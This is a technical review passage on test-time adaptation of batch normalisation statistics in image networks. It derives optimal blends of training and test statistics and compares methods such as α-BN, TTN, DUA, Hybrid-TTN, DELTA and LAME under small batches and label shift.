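For a shift of half a standard deviation (δ = 0.5σ) and a batch of four, the training mean alone has squared error δ² = 0.25σ², and the batch mean alone has the same error, σ²/4 = 0.25σ². Here N* = 4 and α* = 0.5, so the blend's squared error is 0.25 × 0.25σ² + 0.25 × 0.25σ² = 0.125σ², half that of either mean alone.

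N* is also the break-even batch size. The batch mean alone is a better estimate than the training mean alone when σ²/n < δ², that is, when n > N*. This fits the measurements above, in which networks that did worse without adaptation needed fewer images to gain from it.

Under these assumptions, setting α below α* is safe, because expanding E(α) shows that the blend has a lower error than the training mean for any α between 0 and 2α*. If the user in the example had picked N = 16 instead of 4, α would be 0.2 and the squared error 0.17σ², still below the training mean's 0.25σ².

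In 2020, Schneider and colleagues recommended an N between 8 and 128 for batches of fewer than 32 images. Under the formula, 8 is optimal for a shift of about 0.35 standard deviations and 128 for a shift of about 0.09. With N = 16, using the statistics of a single image lowered ResNet-50's mCE on ImageNet-C from 76.7 to 71.4, although their weight α was only 1/17. With eight images and the best N, mCE fell to 65.0, compared with 62.2 for statistics from the whole test set. They chose N using the benchmark's four extra corruptions, which required labelled corrupted images.

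### What the derivation leaves out

The calculation treats the n samples as independent, but a BN layer averages over positions as well as images, and neighbouring positions tend to have similar activations. In a layer with an H-by-W grid, one image therefore counts as somewhere between one sample, if its positions are perfectly correlated, and H × W samples, if they are independent. In the independent case, the best pseudo-count, measured in images, would shrink by a factor of H × W. The effective number of samples per image differs between the large grids of early layers and the small grids of late ones. The ratio σ²/δ² also differs between channels, so a single N for the whole network is a compromise.

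The layer must estimate a variance too. The plain variance of a small sample is too low on average, by a factor of (n − 1)/n, so with two independent samples it is half what it should be. Schneider and colleagues included this in a bound on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one must move the mass of one distribution to turn it into another. For two bell curves, the squared distance is the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. Writing σ_s and σ_t for the training and true test deviations, their lower bound on its expected value is

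L = (σ_t − √[(N·σ_s² + (n − 1)·σ_t²) / (N + n)])² + N²δ²/(N + n)² + n·σ_t²/(N + n)²

The first term is the error in the standard deviation, and the last two are E(α) again, with α = n/(N + n). This is a lower bound because the average of a square root is at most the square root of the average, so the true error in the standard deviation is at least as large as the first term. A matching upper bound adds a term for the random variation of the estimated variance.

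In the example with four samples and equal deviations, L is 0.268σ² for the batch statistics alone, 0.25σ² for the training statistics alone, and 0.129σ² for the blend with N = 4. The minimum moves only slightly, to about N = 4.3, so estimating the variance hardly changes the best blend in this case. Schneider and colleagues report that the values of N that minimise the bounds agree qualitatively with those that worked best for ResNet-50. The model ignores the structure of the network, so one could hardly expect closer agreement.

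Kimura (2025), in *Higher-Order Asymptotics of Test-Time Adaptation for Batch Normalization Statistics*, tried to refine the weight by including skewness, the lopsidedness of a distribution. With n_s training samples, n test samples, and third central moments κ_s and κ_t, the proposed share for the training mean is

λ* = [σ_t²/n − ½(κ_s/n_s^1.5 + κ_t/n^1.5)] / [δ² + σ_s²/n_s + σ_t²/n]

Without the skewness terms, and with a very large training set, λ* equals 1 − α*, which agrees with the simple derivation. The skewness terms are doubtful because the expected squared error of a weighted average of two independent sample means depends only on the means and variances, not on third moments. The units don't match either, because the κ terms have units of activation cubed and the others have units of activation squared. Multiplying every activation by ten would therefore change the supposedly optimal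 weight, even though rescaling doesn't change the problem.

Kimura also bounds the adapted model's risk relative to that of the unadapted model. As the test batch grows, the bound shrinks to the unadapted model's risk, which would mean that adaptation does no harm in large batches. Measurements contradict this. For example, Nado and colleagues reported in 2020 that adaptation reduced accuracy on ImageNet-v2. The proof controls the distance between the adapted mean and the true test mean, so it supports a comparison with a network normalised by the true test mean, not with the unadapted one. The paper has no experiments that might have exposed the problem.

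### The variance of a blend

Averaging two variances does not give the variance of the combined activations. Suppose a share α of the activations come from the test batch, with mean μ and variance σ², and the rest from training, with mean μ_s and variance σ_s². The combined variance is

σ̃² = α·σ² + (1 − α)·σ_s² + α(1 − α)(μ − μ_s)²

The last term arises because the two groups have different means. The test mean lies (1 − α)(μ − μ_s) from the blended mean, and the training mean lies α(μ − μ_s) from it on the other side. Weighting the squares of these distances by α and 1 − α and adding them gives α(1 − α)(μ − μ_s)².

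The noisy sensor described earlier moved a channel from mean 2 and standard deviation 1 to mean 5 and standard deviation 2. An equal blend has mean 3.5 and variance 4.75, of which 2.5 comes from averaging the two variances and 0.25 × 9 = 2.25 comes from the extra term.

| How the deviation is blended | Blended deviation | Test activations' mean after normalising |
|---|---|---|
| Average the two deviations | 1.50 | 1.00 |
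| Average the two variances | 1.58 | 0.95 |
| Include the extra term | 2.18 | 0.69 |

When blending the training and test variances, Lim and colleagues and Su and colleagues include the term α(1 − α)(μ_train − μ_test)², while Schneider and colleagues average the variances alone. The term matters most when the weights are nearly equal and the means are far apart. With α = 0.1, the factor α(1 − α) is only 0.09.

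The full formula gives the correct variance for the pooled activations, but it may not give the best estimate of σ_t, because the extra term adds spread that neither distribution has. In practice, the term also enlarges the divisor where the two means differ, which reduces the remaining offset.

### Fixed weights, and why large batches need them too

The simplest method fixes α in advance. You, Li and Zhao (2021) named it α-BN in *Test-time Batch Statistics Calibration for Covariate Shift*. They set α to 0.1 for image classification and 0.3 for segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel (in their paper, α is the training share, so these values appear as 0.9 and 0.7). They average standard deviations rather than variances. α-BN raised the score of a network trained on images from a video game from 28.4% to 43.9% on segmentation of real street scenes, with no further training.

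In 2023, Lim and colleagues tested constant weights from 0 to 1 on CIFAR-10-C. The table shows the best weight for each batch size and the corresponding pseudo-count, N = n(1 − α)/α. The last column shows the weights that would follow from the derivation if N* were 16.

| Images per batch | Best α | Error at best α | Corresponding N | α for N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.3 | 12.05% | 467 | 0.93 |
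| 64 | 0.3 | 12.29% | 149 | 0.80 |
| 16 | 0.3 | 12.72% | 37 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 14.30% | 16 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 15.14% | 18 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 15.45% | 9 | 0.06 |

For batches of up to four images, the best weights fit a pseudo-count of roughly 9 to 18, much as the derivation predicts. The prediction fails badly for larger batches. Two hundred images give precise statistics, so α should be close to 1, but the best network still had a 70% weight on the training statistics (α = 0.3). Raising α to 0.9 increased the error by about two percentage points, to 14.18%.

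*SPeaR* (2026) reports a similar result, though its method also makes other changes at test time. It tested five blending weights with batches of 4, 16, 64 and 256, keeping the total number of updates fixed. An equal blend of training and test-batch statistics gave the lowest error at every batch size, on both CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C. Under a fixed pseudo-count, the best blend would have shifted steadily towards the test-batch statistics as batch size increased.

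So the training statistics must do more than reduce noise. You et al. (2021) argue that the network learned its weights together with the training statistics, and that replacing those statistics completely creates a mismatch. They tested three datasets in which the test images differ in source or style from the training images, such as paintings for a network trained on photographs, cartoons and sketches. Test-batch normalisation lowered accuracy on all three: from 77.2% to 57.9% on VLCS, from 85.3% to 83.7% on PACS, and from 66.5% to 63.9% on Office-Home. Accuracy on Office-Home fell even with batches of 200.

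They then trained a new classifier, with labels, on the network's internal features for the new images. It made fewer errors on features from test-batch normalisation than on features from the unadapted network. The adapted features therefore still contained the information about the classes, but the original classifier could no longer use it as well. This fits a mismatch between the features and the original classifier better than estimation error. However, the images in each class also spread out more after adaptation, which would make them harder to separate near the old boundaries.

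*Skeleton-Guided Progressive Test-Time Adaptation for Thin Curvilinear Structures* (2026) bases its blending rule on the mismatch. Its method, ProgBN, adapts segmentation networks to one image at a time and gradually retrains the affine parameters. These parameters still suit the training statistics at the start, so those statistics get most of the weight. After n images, the training statistics and the current image's statistics are weighted in the ratio τ to √n. ProgBN discards each image's statistics after use, so its estimates never become more precise. The weight therefore follows the progress of the affine parameters, even though the formula resembles a pseudo-count.

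### Weights learned for each channel

TTN, the method of Lim and colleagues, learns a separate α for every channel in an extra training phase after ordinary training, using labelled training images and keeping all the original weights frozen.

To find starting values, they pass 1,024 training images and altered copies of them (with changed colours, for example) through the network. For each channel they compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the affine parameters γ and β, which shows how a small change in each would affect the error. If the clean and altered images give gradients in different directions, the channel is sensitive to appearance. With s_γ and s_β for the average cosine similarities, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the starting weight is

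A = [1 − ½(s_γ + s_β)]²

Sensitive channels therefore start with more weight on the test batch. The method then trains the weights on altered training images to minimise the ordinary classification loss plus ‖α − A‖², a penalty that keeps the weights near their starting values. The weights stay fixed after deployment.

The learned weights are large in early layers and small in late ones, with an average of 0.40. This agrees with Benz and colleagues, who found that adapting the front third of a network produces most of the gain. Varying α between channels also lowers the error. Replacing all the weights with their average raised the mean error over six batch sizes from 13.89% to 15.89%, and using one average per layer raised it to 14.77%.

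The choice of alterations made little difference. Training the weights on the actual test corruptions gave an average error of 11.67% with batches of 200, the same as training them on the standard alterations.

However, comparing TTN with a badly chosen constant overstates its advantage. In the sweep of constant weights, α = 0.2 averaged 13.91% error over the same batch sizes, practically the same as TTN. TTN was better with batches of 200 images (11.67% against 12.46%) but worse with a single image (17.99% against 15.64%). Someone deploying a network would not know in advance that 0.2 was a good choice, which is an argument for learning the weights.

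TTN is weak on single images because it learned its weights with batches of 200, in which the test statistics are reliable. On CIFAR-100-C, its error on single images was 57.71%, compared with 46.75% for the unadapted model. Multiplying the learned weights by 0.4 lowered the single-image error on CIFAR-10-C to 15.17%, but raised the error with batches of 200 to 13.20%.

Segmentation networks often process only a few large images at a time, but each image has many positions to average over. Lim and colleagues took a network trained on the Cityscapes street scenes and tested it on another collection, Mapillary, in batches of two. The unadapted network scored 54.37, test-batch normalisation 47.61 and TTN 56.92 (higher is better). Averaging over thousands of positions therefore did not make up for having only two scenes.

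### Moving averages

Mirza, Micorek and colleagues (2021), in *The Norm Must Go On*, use a running average that starts from the training statistics and moves a little towards each new image. Their method, DUA, updates the mean after image k as

μ̂ₖ = (1 − wₖ) · μ̂ₖ₋₁ + wₖ · μₖ, with wₖ = ρₖ + ζ and ρₖ = ω · ρₖ₋₁

and the variance in the same way. The momentum ρ starts at 0.1 and shrinks by the factor ω at each step, while the small constant ζ sets a floor. Early images therefore move the statistics quickly, and later ones refine them.

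Once the training statistics have faded, a running average with constant weight w has w/(2 − w) times the variance of a single-image estimate, if the images are independent. At w = 0.1, it is as precise as a plain average over 19 images, no matter how many images have been processed. A smaller constant weight makes the average more precise but slower to move away from the training statistics. The decaying weight starts large, so the average adapts quickly, and then shrinks, so the average becomes more precise. It also needs a floor, because otherwise it would shrink so quickly that the training statistics would keep a permanent share of the average and the network would stop responding to new conditions.

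In 2021, Mirza and colleagues compared errors at severity 5 for DUA, which used less than 1% of the test images, and for normalisation with statistics from the entire test set.

| Benchmark | Unadapted | Whole test set | DUA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, ResNet-26 | 49.2% | 32.9% | 26.8% |
| CIFAR-100-C, ResNet-26 | 73.2% | 59.6% | 57.3% |
| ImageNet-C | 86.2% | 77.3% | 78.2% |

Statistics estimated from the whole test set have almost no estimation error, yet DUA did better than using them on both CIFAR benchmarks. This is probably because DUA retains some influence from the training statistics, which would agree with the large-batch results above.

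Su and colleagues use a moving average of the test statistics and set its momentum according to the batch size. In their 2023 tests, the moving average alone reduced the single-image error on CIFAR-10-C from 89.83% to 24.95%, and blending it with the training statistics layer by layer lowered the error to 21.05%. Blending helped far more on ImageNet-C, where it reduced the single-image error from 84.74% to 68.79%.

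Their blending rule goes against the derivation above. It gives the training statistics more weight, up to a half, in layers where the two sets of statistics differ more, on the grounds that this keeps the network stable. The formula for N* gives them less weight in those layers, and TTN also gives more weight to the test batch in sensitive channels. Su and colleagues' ablation compares their blend with no blend, so it does not show that giving the training statistics more weight in those layers works better than giving them less.

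With a moving average, Su and colleagues observed poor results on the first images of a stream, before the average had settled. The method also relies on recent images being representative of the next one, which they would not be after a sudden change of scene.

### Augmented copies of one image

Another way to fill a batch is to make altered copies of the one image available. DUA does this with random flips, crops and rotations before computing each update. MixNorm, introduced by Hu and colleagues in 2021, also combines such copies with a moving average, according to Lim and colleagues. SITA, a single-image adaptation method also from 2021, mixes the image's statistics with the training statistics using a preset weight.

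Copies cannot replace new images, because twenty crops of a dog photograph all show the same dog. They reduce the error caused by the photograph's framing but not by its content. On CIFAR-10-C, MixNorm's reported error for single images is 15.09%, compared with 15.47% for α-BN, which makes no copies. Mirza and colleagues likewise found that DUA could work without copies, although they stabilised it and improved its results. Most of the improvement over 90.00% error therefore comes from keeping the training statistics in the blend.

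In medical imaging, *Single Image Test-Time Adaptation via Multi-View Co-Training* (2025) warns that statistics from patches of one scan can make a segmentation network worse. It suggests that training statistics may remain a reasonable estimate for a new scanner if the training data were diverse.

### Class diversity in small batches

Su and colleagues argue that small batches fail mainly because they contain few classes, and secondarily because they contain few images. A batch of two images from CIFAR-10 contains at most two of the ten classes, so its mean reflects those classes as well as the corruption. They found that estimates and accuracy improved when their moving average included more classes in the statistics.

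Their count of the classes needs correcting. They give 1.82 as the expected number of classes in a batch of two, and 9.57 in a batch of 200. For independent draws from K equally common classes, the expected number is

K · [1 − (1 − 1/K)ⁿ]

which gives 1.90 for two images, 3.44 for four, 8.15 for 16, and practically all ten for 200. Their formula treats every possible division of the batch among the classes as equally likely, but two images of different classes can arise in twice as many ways as two images of given identical classes. The correction leaves their general point standing, since a batch of four still misses more than half the classes.

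Class diversity is better understood as part of the estimation error than as a rival to it. The variance of an activation is the sum of the variance within classes, σ_W², and the variance between class averages, σ_B². For a random batch of n images, treating each image as one sample, the batch mean has variance

(σ_W² + σ_B²) / n

In the earlier example, two equally common classes are centred on −2 and +2. If each has a standard deviation of 1, the within-class variance σ_W² is 1 and the between-class variance σ_B² is 4. The mean of a batch of four random images then has variance (1 + 4)/4 = 1.25, of which 1.00 comes from the random mix of classes. If every batch held exactly two images of each class, the variance would be only 0.25, the same as for 20 random images. The class mix can therefore cause most of the error, particularly in late layers, where channels respond strongly to particular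 classes.

The moving average can't separate the effect of having few images from the effect of having few classes, because it adds both. Lim and colleagues tested the effect of class variety more cleanly by filling batches of 200 images mostly with one class, and the error rate rose to 77.60%.

### How the methods compare

Lim and colleagues report CIFAR-10-C results for most of the blends, so these can be compared directly. The pseudo-count row uses the N that Schneider and colleagues found best for each batch size, from 16 for a single image to 256 for a batch of 200. The MixNorm figures come from the MixNorm paper.

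| Method | 200 images | 16 images | 4 images | 1 image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted model | 18.27% | 18.27% | 18.27% | 18.27% |
| Test-batch normalisation | 14.49% | 17.10% | 26.28% | 90.00% |
| Pseudo-count | 12.21% | 12.89% | 14.51% | 16.14% |
| α-BN | 13.78% | 13.89% | 14.54% | 15.47% |
| MixNorm | 13.85% | 14.23% | 14.60% (5 images) | 15.09% |
| TTN | 11.67% | 12.13% | 13.93% | 17.99% |

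All the blends beat the unadapted model at every batch size, and the differences between them are small compared with the failure they prevent. In 2021, DUA reached 12.1% with the same architecture while processing one image at a time. It can do this because its statistics accumulate over the stream, while the methods in the table, except MixNorm, use only the current batch.

The ranking does not carry over reliably to other networks. Lim et al. and Su et al. both tested a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C at severity 5 with batches of 64, and got nearly opposite rankings.

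| Method | Error, Lim and colleagues | Error, Su and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unadapted model | 93.34% | 82.00% |
| Test-batch normalisation | 74.24% | 68.60% |
| Pseudo-count | 77.86% | 64.13% |
| α-BN | 86.06% | 63.38% |

The unadapted error of 82.00% is close to the 80.6% that Mehrbod and colleagues measured in 2025 over 19 corruptions, so the network or image processing behind the 93.34% was probably unusual. A network with such a high unadapted error needs a larger correction than α-BN's small weight provides. Su and colleagues' CIFAR-10-C network, which had an unadapted error of 43.50%, showed the same problem. With 200 images, α-BN reduced the error to 30.60%, while test-batch normalisation reduced it to 20.35%. A low fixed α protects well against tiny batches, but it can lose much of the gain when the shift is large and the batch is adequate.

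The methods also differ in what someone must prepare before deployment.

| Method | What it needs before deployment | What it keeps while running |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-count | A choice of N, ideally checked on labelled shifted images | Nothing |
| α-BN | A choice of α | Nothing |
| TTN | Labelled training images and an extra training phase | Nothing |
| DUA | A momentum schedule and a set of alterations | Running statistics |
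| MixNorm | A mixing weight and a set of alterations | Running statistics |
| Su and colleagues' method | The number of classes and the training batch size | Running statistics and layer weights |

Su and colleagues describe their method as tuning-free, but they fixed several of its constants in advance, including the cap of one half on the training share. TTN is the only method in the table that needs the training data, so anyone who has the trained network but not that data cannot use it.

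## Batches whose class mix differs from training

Collecting more images gives a more precise estimate of the incoming images' mean, but this does not help if that mean is the wrong one to subtract. For example, ten thousand scans from a ward where nearly every patient is ill give a very precise mean, but it reflects the illness as well as the scanner.

### A precise estimate of the wrong mean

Suppose class k makes up a share pₖ of the training images and qₖ of the test images. In one channel, its activations average mₖ in training and mₖ′ under the new conditions. Between training and test, the channel's mean changes by

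Σ qₖmₖ′ − Σ pₖmₖ = Σ qₖ(mₖ′ − mₖ) + Σ (qₖ − pₖ)mₖ

The first sum on the right is the change within the classes, such as the effect of fog. The second comes only from the class proportions. Test-batch normalisation should remove only the first, but it removes both because an unlabelled batch gives only their total.

The two-class example of Burns and Steinhardt, with centres at −2 and +2, shows how re-centring can increase error when the class mix changes. Each class has a standard deviation of 1, and the classifier decides by the sign of the activation. Without re-centring, it misclassifies 2.3% of each class, so its error is 2.3% whatever the class mix. When the negative class makes up seven-eighths of the images, re-centring adds 1.5 to every activation. The negative class then centres on −0.5, and 30.9% of it lies on the wrong side of 0. The positive class moves to 3.5 and is almost always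 classified correctly. The total error rises to about 27% (7/8 × 30.9%).

Correcting the variance as well makes no difference here, because stretching the activations around their new mean does not change their signs.

Re-centring by test-batch normalisation has the same effect as moving the boundary from 0 to −1.5, which is the wrong direction. The best boundary for this class mix is above 0, at ln(7)/4 ≈ 0.49, because an ambiguous image is more likely to belong to the more common class. That boundary would lower the error to 1.4%.

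The damage grows slowly at first and then quickly:

| Share of the negative class | Batch mean | Error on the negative class | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 60% | −0.4 | 5.5% | 3.6% |
| 75% | −1.0 | 15.9% | 11.9% |
| 87.5% | −1.5 | 30.9% | 27.0% |
| 100% | −2.0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |

Adapting can be better than doing nothing if the covariate shift is large. Suppose a new camera adds 3 to every activation, and seven-eighths of the images are negative. The negative class now centres on +1, so the unadapted classifier mislabels 84% of negative images and has a total error of 73.6%. Test-batch normalisation removes the camera's effect along with the effect of the class mix, and its error is 27.0%, as before.

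### How much accuracy falls on images

Vianna, Chaudhary and colleagues (*Channel-Selective Normalization for Label-Shift Robust Test-Time Adaptation*, 2024) trained a 26-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with balanced classes and drew test batches of 500 images from one, three, five or all ten classes. Batches this large leave little estimation error in the statistics. The table gives the accuracy without adaptation and the change, in percentage points, from test-batch normalisation.

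| Classes in the batch | Clean, unadapted | Change | Severity 5, unadapted | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0% | −75.1 | 59.2% | −42.2 |
| 3 | 95.2% | −32.4 | 55.4% | −3.5 |
| 5 | 94.9% | −15.2 | 56.5% | +9.0 |
| 10 | 93.5% | −1.6 | 53.1% | +25.2 |

With single-class batches, accuracy after adaptation is 19.9% on clean images and 17.0% at severity 5. The drop is smaller on corrupted images only because the unadapted model was already less accurate on them. With five classes per batch, adaptation lowers accuracy on clean images and raises it on badly corrupted ones, as in the camera example.

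ImageNet shows the same pattern. Adapting on single-class batches reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy on clean images from 70.8% to 0.8%. With ten of the 1,000 classes present, adaptation lowered accuracy by 14.7 points on clean images but raised it by 5.0 points at corruption severity 5.

In 2021, Burns and Steinhardt tested adaptation on CIFAR-10-C, keeping only the first few classes in the test set while letting the network answer with any of the ten. Accuracy after adaptation fell from 83.6% with all ten classes to below 50% with one.

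Moderate imbalance seems to do much less harm. In *DELTA*, Zhao, Chen and Xia (2023) resampled CIFAR-100-C so that some classes were more common than others. Test-batch normalisation had an accuracy of 64.6% with balanced classes, and 64.3% and 64.2% at two degrees of imbalance. On ImageNet-C, its accuracy stayed close to 31.5%. They conclude that this kind of imbalance has little effect on the statistics.

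However, Zhao and colleagues report accuracy averaged over classes, which weights common and rare classes equally. In the two-class example, averaging this way would reduce the error from 27.0% to 15.4%. Their figures may therefore understate the loss in per-image accuracy. When Vianna and colleagues drew uneven class proportions at random for CIFAR-10, using a moderate setting for the unevenness, adaptation lowered accuracy by 10.0 points on clean images and raised it by 16.6 points at severity 5.

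### Why the commonest class suffers most

In the two-class example, nearly all the errors fall on the more common class. Vianna and colleagues saw the same pattern on images when they adapted a network to a batch from a single CIFAR-10 class and measured its accuracy on every class. Accuracy collapsed on the class in the batch, while accuracy on the other classes fell less or rose slightly.

Their explanation is that, in the last layers of a trained network, images of one class form a tight cluster, and the centres of different clusters lie in nearly perpendicular directions. Subtracting the centre of one cluster moves that class towards the decision boundary but hardly affects the others.

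A simplified network with K classes makes this concrete. An image of class k has strength r in direction k and zero in the others, and the class scores are the strengths after the mean has gone. Class 1 makes up a share q of the batch, and the other classes divide the rest equally. The batch mean is then qr in direction 1 and (1 − q)r/(K − 1) in each other direction. After subtraction, an image of class 1 leads every other class by

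r · (1 − q) · K/(K − 1)

With ten equally common classes, q is 0.1 and the lead is r. It falls to 0.56r when class 1 makes up half the batch, to 0.11r at nine-tenths, and to zero when it fills the batch. An image of class 2 keeps its lead of r over classes 3 to 10, and its lead over class 1 grows. (The calculation leaves out the division by the standard deviation, which cannot restore a lead of zero.)

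This is an unfortunate way to fail, because the class that loses its margin is the one that most of the images belong to.

### Why late layers do most of the damage

The class term in the decomposition above, Σ (qₖ − pₖ)mₖ, is zero if a channel has the same average activation for every class. Channels in early layers come close to this, since they respond to edges and colours, which occur in all classes. Channels in late layers respond to more class-specific patterns, so their average activations differ widely between classes.

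Burns and Steinhardt tested this on a network with 37 BN layers by leaving some of the first or last layers unadapted. When they left the last 16 unadapted, accuracy on CIFAR-10-C stayed high even with a single class in the test set. Leaving the first layers unadapted instead did not help. Results were similar on TinyImageNet, although the difference between leaving out first and last layers was smaller on its corrupted version.

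Vianna and colleagues adapted their ResNet-26 only up to a chosen layer and varied that layer. On clean images with few classes, accuracy fell slowly at first and faster as they included later layers. On corrupted images, stopping between layers 8 and 15 of about 30 worked well. The partly adapted network did much better than the unadapted model when the classes were balanced. When few classes were present, it beat full adaptation by a wide margin and often beat the unadapted model too. Stopping early loses fairly little of the benefit of adaptation because, as Benz and colleagues found, adapting the front third of a network usually brings most of the gain.

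They also listed the 10% of channels in each layer whose statistics changed most. The lists for a single-class batch and a batch with all the classes overlapped more in early layers than in late ones. The lists for two single-class batches, such as planes and cats, could differ substantially throughout the network. A fixed cut-off by depth can't account for these differences, because a channel may be safe to adapt with one class mix and harmful to adapt with another.

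### Choosing which channels to adapt

Leaving the late layers unadapted needs no training data and no extra computation. But the best layer to stop adapting at isn't known in advance, and checking it would take labelled images.

Vianna and colleagues replace this choice with Hybrid-TTN, which selects individual channels. (In this name, "TTN" means plain test-batch normalisation, not the learned blend of Lim and colleagues.)

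Before deployment, the method passes labelled training images through the network one class at a time. For each channel it compares the statistics of class c, μ_c and σ_c, with the training statistics, μ_s and σ_s:

S(c) = (μ_s − μ_c)² + (σ_s − σ_c)²

A high score means that a batch full of class c would change the channel's statistics a lot even if the images had not changed. At test time, the method averages the scores, weighting each class by its assumed share of the batch. The channels with the highest averages keep their training statistics, and the rest use test-batch statistics. The share of channels that keep their training statistics rises linearly from 0% in the first BN layer to 100% in the last.

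The first pass assumes all classes are equally common. Its predictions (pseudo-labels, which stand in for the missing true labels) give an estimate of the class proportions. The second pass repeats the selection using this estimate.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a channel that responds to wheels scores 9 for trucks and 0.2 for each of nine other classes, while a texture channel scores 1.2 for every class. If the ten classes are equally common, the wheel channel averages 1.08, so it looks safer to adapt than the texture channel. If the first pass predicts that the whole batch is trucks, the wheel channel's score becomes 9, and it is among the first to keep its training statistics.

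Vianna and colleagues tested the parts separately on single-class CIFAR-10 batches. The table shows the change in accuracy, in points, from the unadapted model.

| Version | Clean | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Test-batch normalisation | −75.1 | −42.2 |
| Depth rule with randomly chosen channels | −21.9 | −14.1 |
| Class scores, equal proportions assumed | −14.1 | −1.3 |
| Hybrid-TTN, proportions from pseudo-labels | −8.0 | +3.8 |
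| Class scores, true proportions given | −7.8 | +8.1 |

On clean images, the depth rule recovers 53 of the 67 points that the full method recovers, without using any information about classes. Pseudo-labels work almost as well as the true proportions on clean images, but less well at severity 5, where the first pass makes more mistakes.

The average gain of 3.8 points combines large improvements on some corruptions with losses on others. Hybrid-TTN beat the unadapted model on 8 of 19 corruption types. With reduced contrast, accuracy rose from 36.5% to 73.8%, but with JPEG compression it fell from 70.2% to 52.9%.

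On ImageNet, Hybrid-TTN still lost 22.4 points on clean single-class batches. It also gains less than test-batch normalisation when the classes are well mixed, so it is a worse choice for someone who expects balanced batches. At severity 5, it gained 23.1 points on balanced CIFAR-10 batches, against 25.2 for test-batch normalisation, and 7.1 against 10.7 on ImageNet batches with 500 classes.

### Averaging over batches and reweighting classes

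DELTA, the method of Zhao and colleagues, has two parts. The first, test-time batch renormalisation, corrects the batch's normalisation with moving averages over the test batches. Writing v for an activation, μ and σ for the batch's statistics, and μ̄ and σ̄ for the moving averages, the output before the affine parameters is

v* = r · (v − μ)/σ + d, where r = σ/σ̄ and d = (μ − μ̄)/σ̄

Substituting r and d gives (v − μ̄)/σ̄, so the output is the same as normalising with the moving averages. The longer form matters only for methods that also train the network at test time, because DELTA treats r and d as constants when it computes gradients. Tent, one such method, adjusts the affine parameters to make predictions more confident. On CIFAR-100-C in 2023, Tent scored 68.5% with batch statistics, 21.8% with plain moving averages and 68.8% with renormalisation.

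A moving average helps if an uneven class mix evens out over several batches. If the mix is permanently uneven, the average settles on the same wrong value that one very large batch would give. In the two-class example, it would settle on −1.5.

The second part, dynamic online reweighting, keeps common classes from dominating test-time training. It maintains a running average z of the predicted class probabilities. An image with predicted class k gets the weight 1/(z[k] + ε), where ε is a small constant, and the method then rescales the weights to average 1. If one class has an average probability of 0.5 and another 0.05, an image predicted as the second class gets about ten times the weight of one predicted as the first. The weighting changes what the network learns from the batch, but not the BN statistics.

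Under the stronger of the two imbalances above, adding both parts raised Tent's accuracy from 67.7% to 68.6% on CIFAR-100-C and from 42.0% to 44.2% on ImageNet-C. The gains were about as large with balanced classes, so they are weak evidence of any benefit specific to label shift.

Zhao and colleagues also counted how often a network predicted each class on the balanced CIFAR-100 test set, which has 100 images per class. On clean images, the most and least frequently predicted classes differed by 46 predictions. With Gaussian noise, the difference was 956 for the unadapted model and about 122 with moving-average statistics. An unadapted model's predictions can therefore suggest a severe label shift where there is none. This supports estimating the class proportions with a partly adapted network, as Hybrid-TTN does.

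### Correcting the outputs instead

Boudiaf, Mueller and colleagues (2022), in *Parameter-free Online Test-time Adaptation*, leave the whole network unchanged, including its training statistics. Their method, LAME, adjusts only the predicted probabilities, so that images with similar internal features get similar answers. If qᵢ holds the network's class probabilities for image i, and wᵢⱼ measures the similarity of images i and j, LAME looks for new probabilities zᵢ that minimise

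Σᵢ KL(zᵢ ‖ qᵢ) − Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ (zᵢ · zⱼ)

The first term, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises moving away from the network's own answer. The second rewards agreement between similar images. LAME solves this by repeating one update until the values settle:

zᵢ(k) ∝ qᵢ(k) · exp(Σⱼ wᵢⱼ zⱼ(k))

Suppose the network gives one image a 90% chance of being a cat, and a similar image a 45% chance of being a cat and a 55% chance of being a dog. If the similarity between them is 1 and each image's similarity to itself is ignored, the first update raises the second image's cat probability to 65%, which changes its predicted class from dog to cat.

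An uneven class mix can't distort the normalisation in LAME, because the network doesn't use the batch's statistics. For the same reason, LAME doesn't undo the effect of fog on the activations.

In 2022, Boudiaf and colleagues tested three versions of ResNet-50 in seven scenarios, including some with a few common classes and many rare ones. On average, the unadapted model scored 51.0%, test-batch normalisation 46.9% and LAME 55.0%. LAME's largest gains came from streams in which neighbouring images shared a class. It did not help when classes were balanced and images arrived in random order, and at worst it scored about half a point below the unadapted model.

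Later results vary on how much accuracy LAME loses in other conditions. On imbalanced but randomly ordered images, Zhao and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy from 53.3% to 50.6% on CIFAR-100-C and from 17.9% to 17.2% on ImageNet-C. Vianna and colleagues found that on single-class CIFAR-10 batches it gained 2.4 points on clean images and 7.8 at corruption severity 5. But it lost 35.9 points at severity 5 when batches contained all ten classes, and 55.2 points on clean ImageNet batches with 500 classes. Two other groups saw only small losses with balanced classes, so these large losses are probably due in part to the batch size of 500 or the similarity settings.

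Another way to correct the outputs is to estimate the class proportions and favour the common classes, which moves the boundary in the direction that the two-class example calls for. *In Search of Lost Online Test-time Adaptation* (2023), a survey, describes such a prior correction in a method called ROID. ROID takes the average predicted probability p̂ of each class in the batch and smooths it towards equal proportions. With K classes and a smoothing constant γ,

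p̄ = (p̂ + γ) / (1 + γK)

With ten classes and γ = 0.1, smoothing reduces an average prediction of 0.7 to 0.4. This limits the damage if the predictions behind the estimate are wrong.

### Separate statistics for each class

A more direct solution keeps the class proportions out of the statistics. *pFedBBN* (2025) sorts the images by pseudo-label, keeps a running mean and variance for each class, and then averages over the classes with equal weights. In the two-class example, the class means are −2 and +2, so their average is 0 whether the negative class makes up half the images or seven-eighths. If the camera adds 3 to every value, the average becomes 3, which is the amount to remove.

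How well this works depends on how accurate the pseudo-labels are. If a corruption makes the network classify most images as frogs, the frog statistics would include most images. If a class never appears, its statistics aren't updated, so the average mixes current values with outdated ones.

Networks that normalise each image separately avoid the problem. In 2025, *Adapt in the Wild* identified the BN layer as a key obstacle to stable adaptation under imbalanced label shift, and found that networks with group or layer normalisation were more stable.

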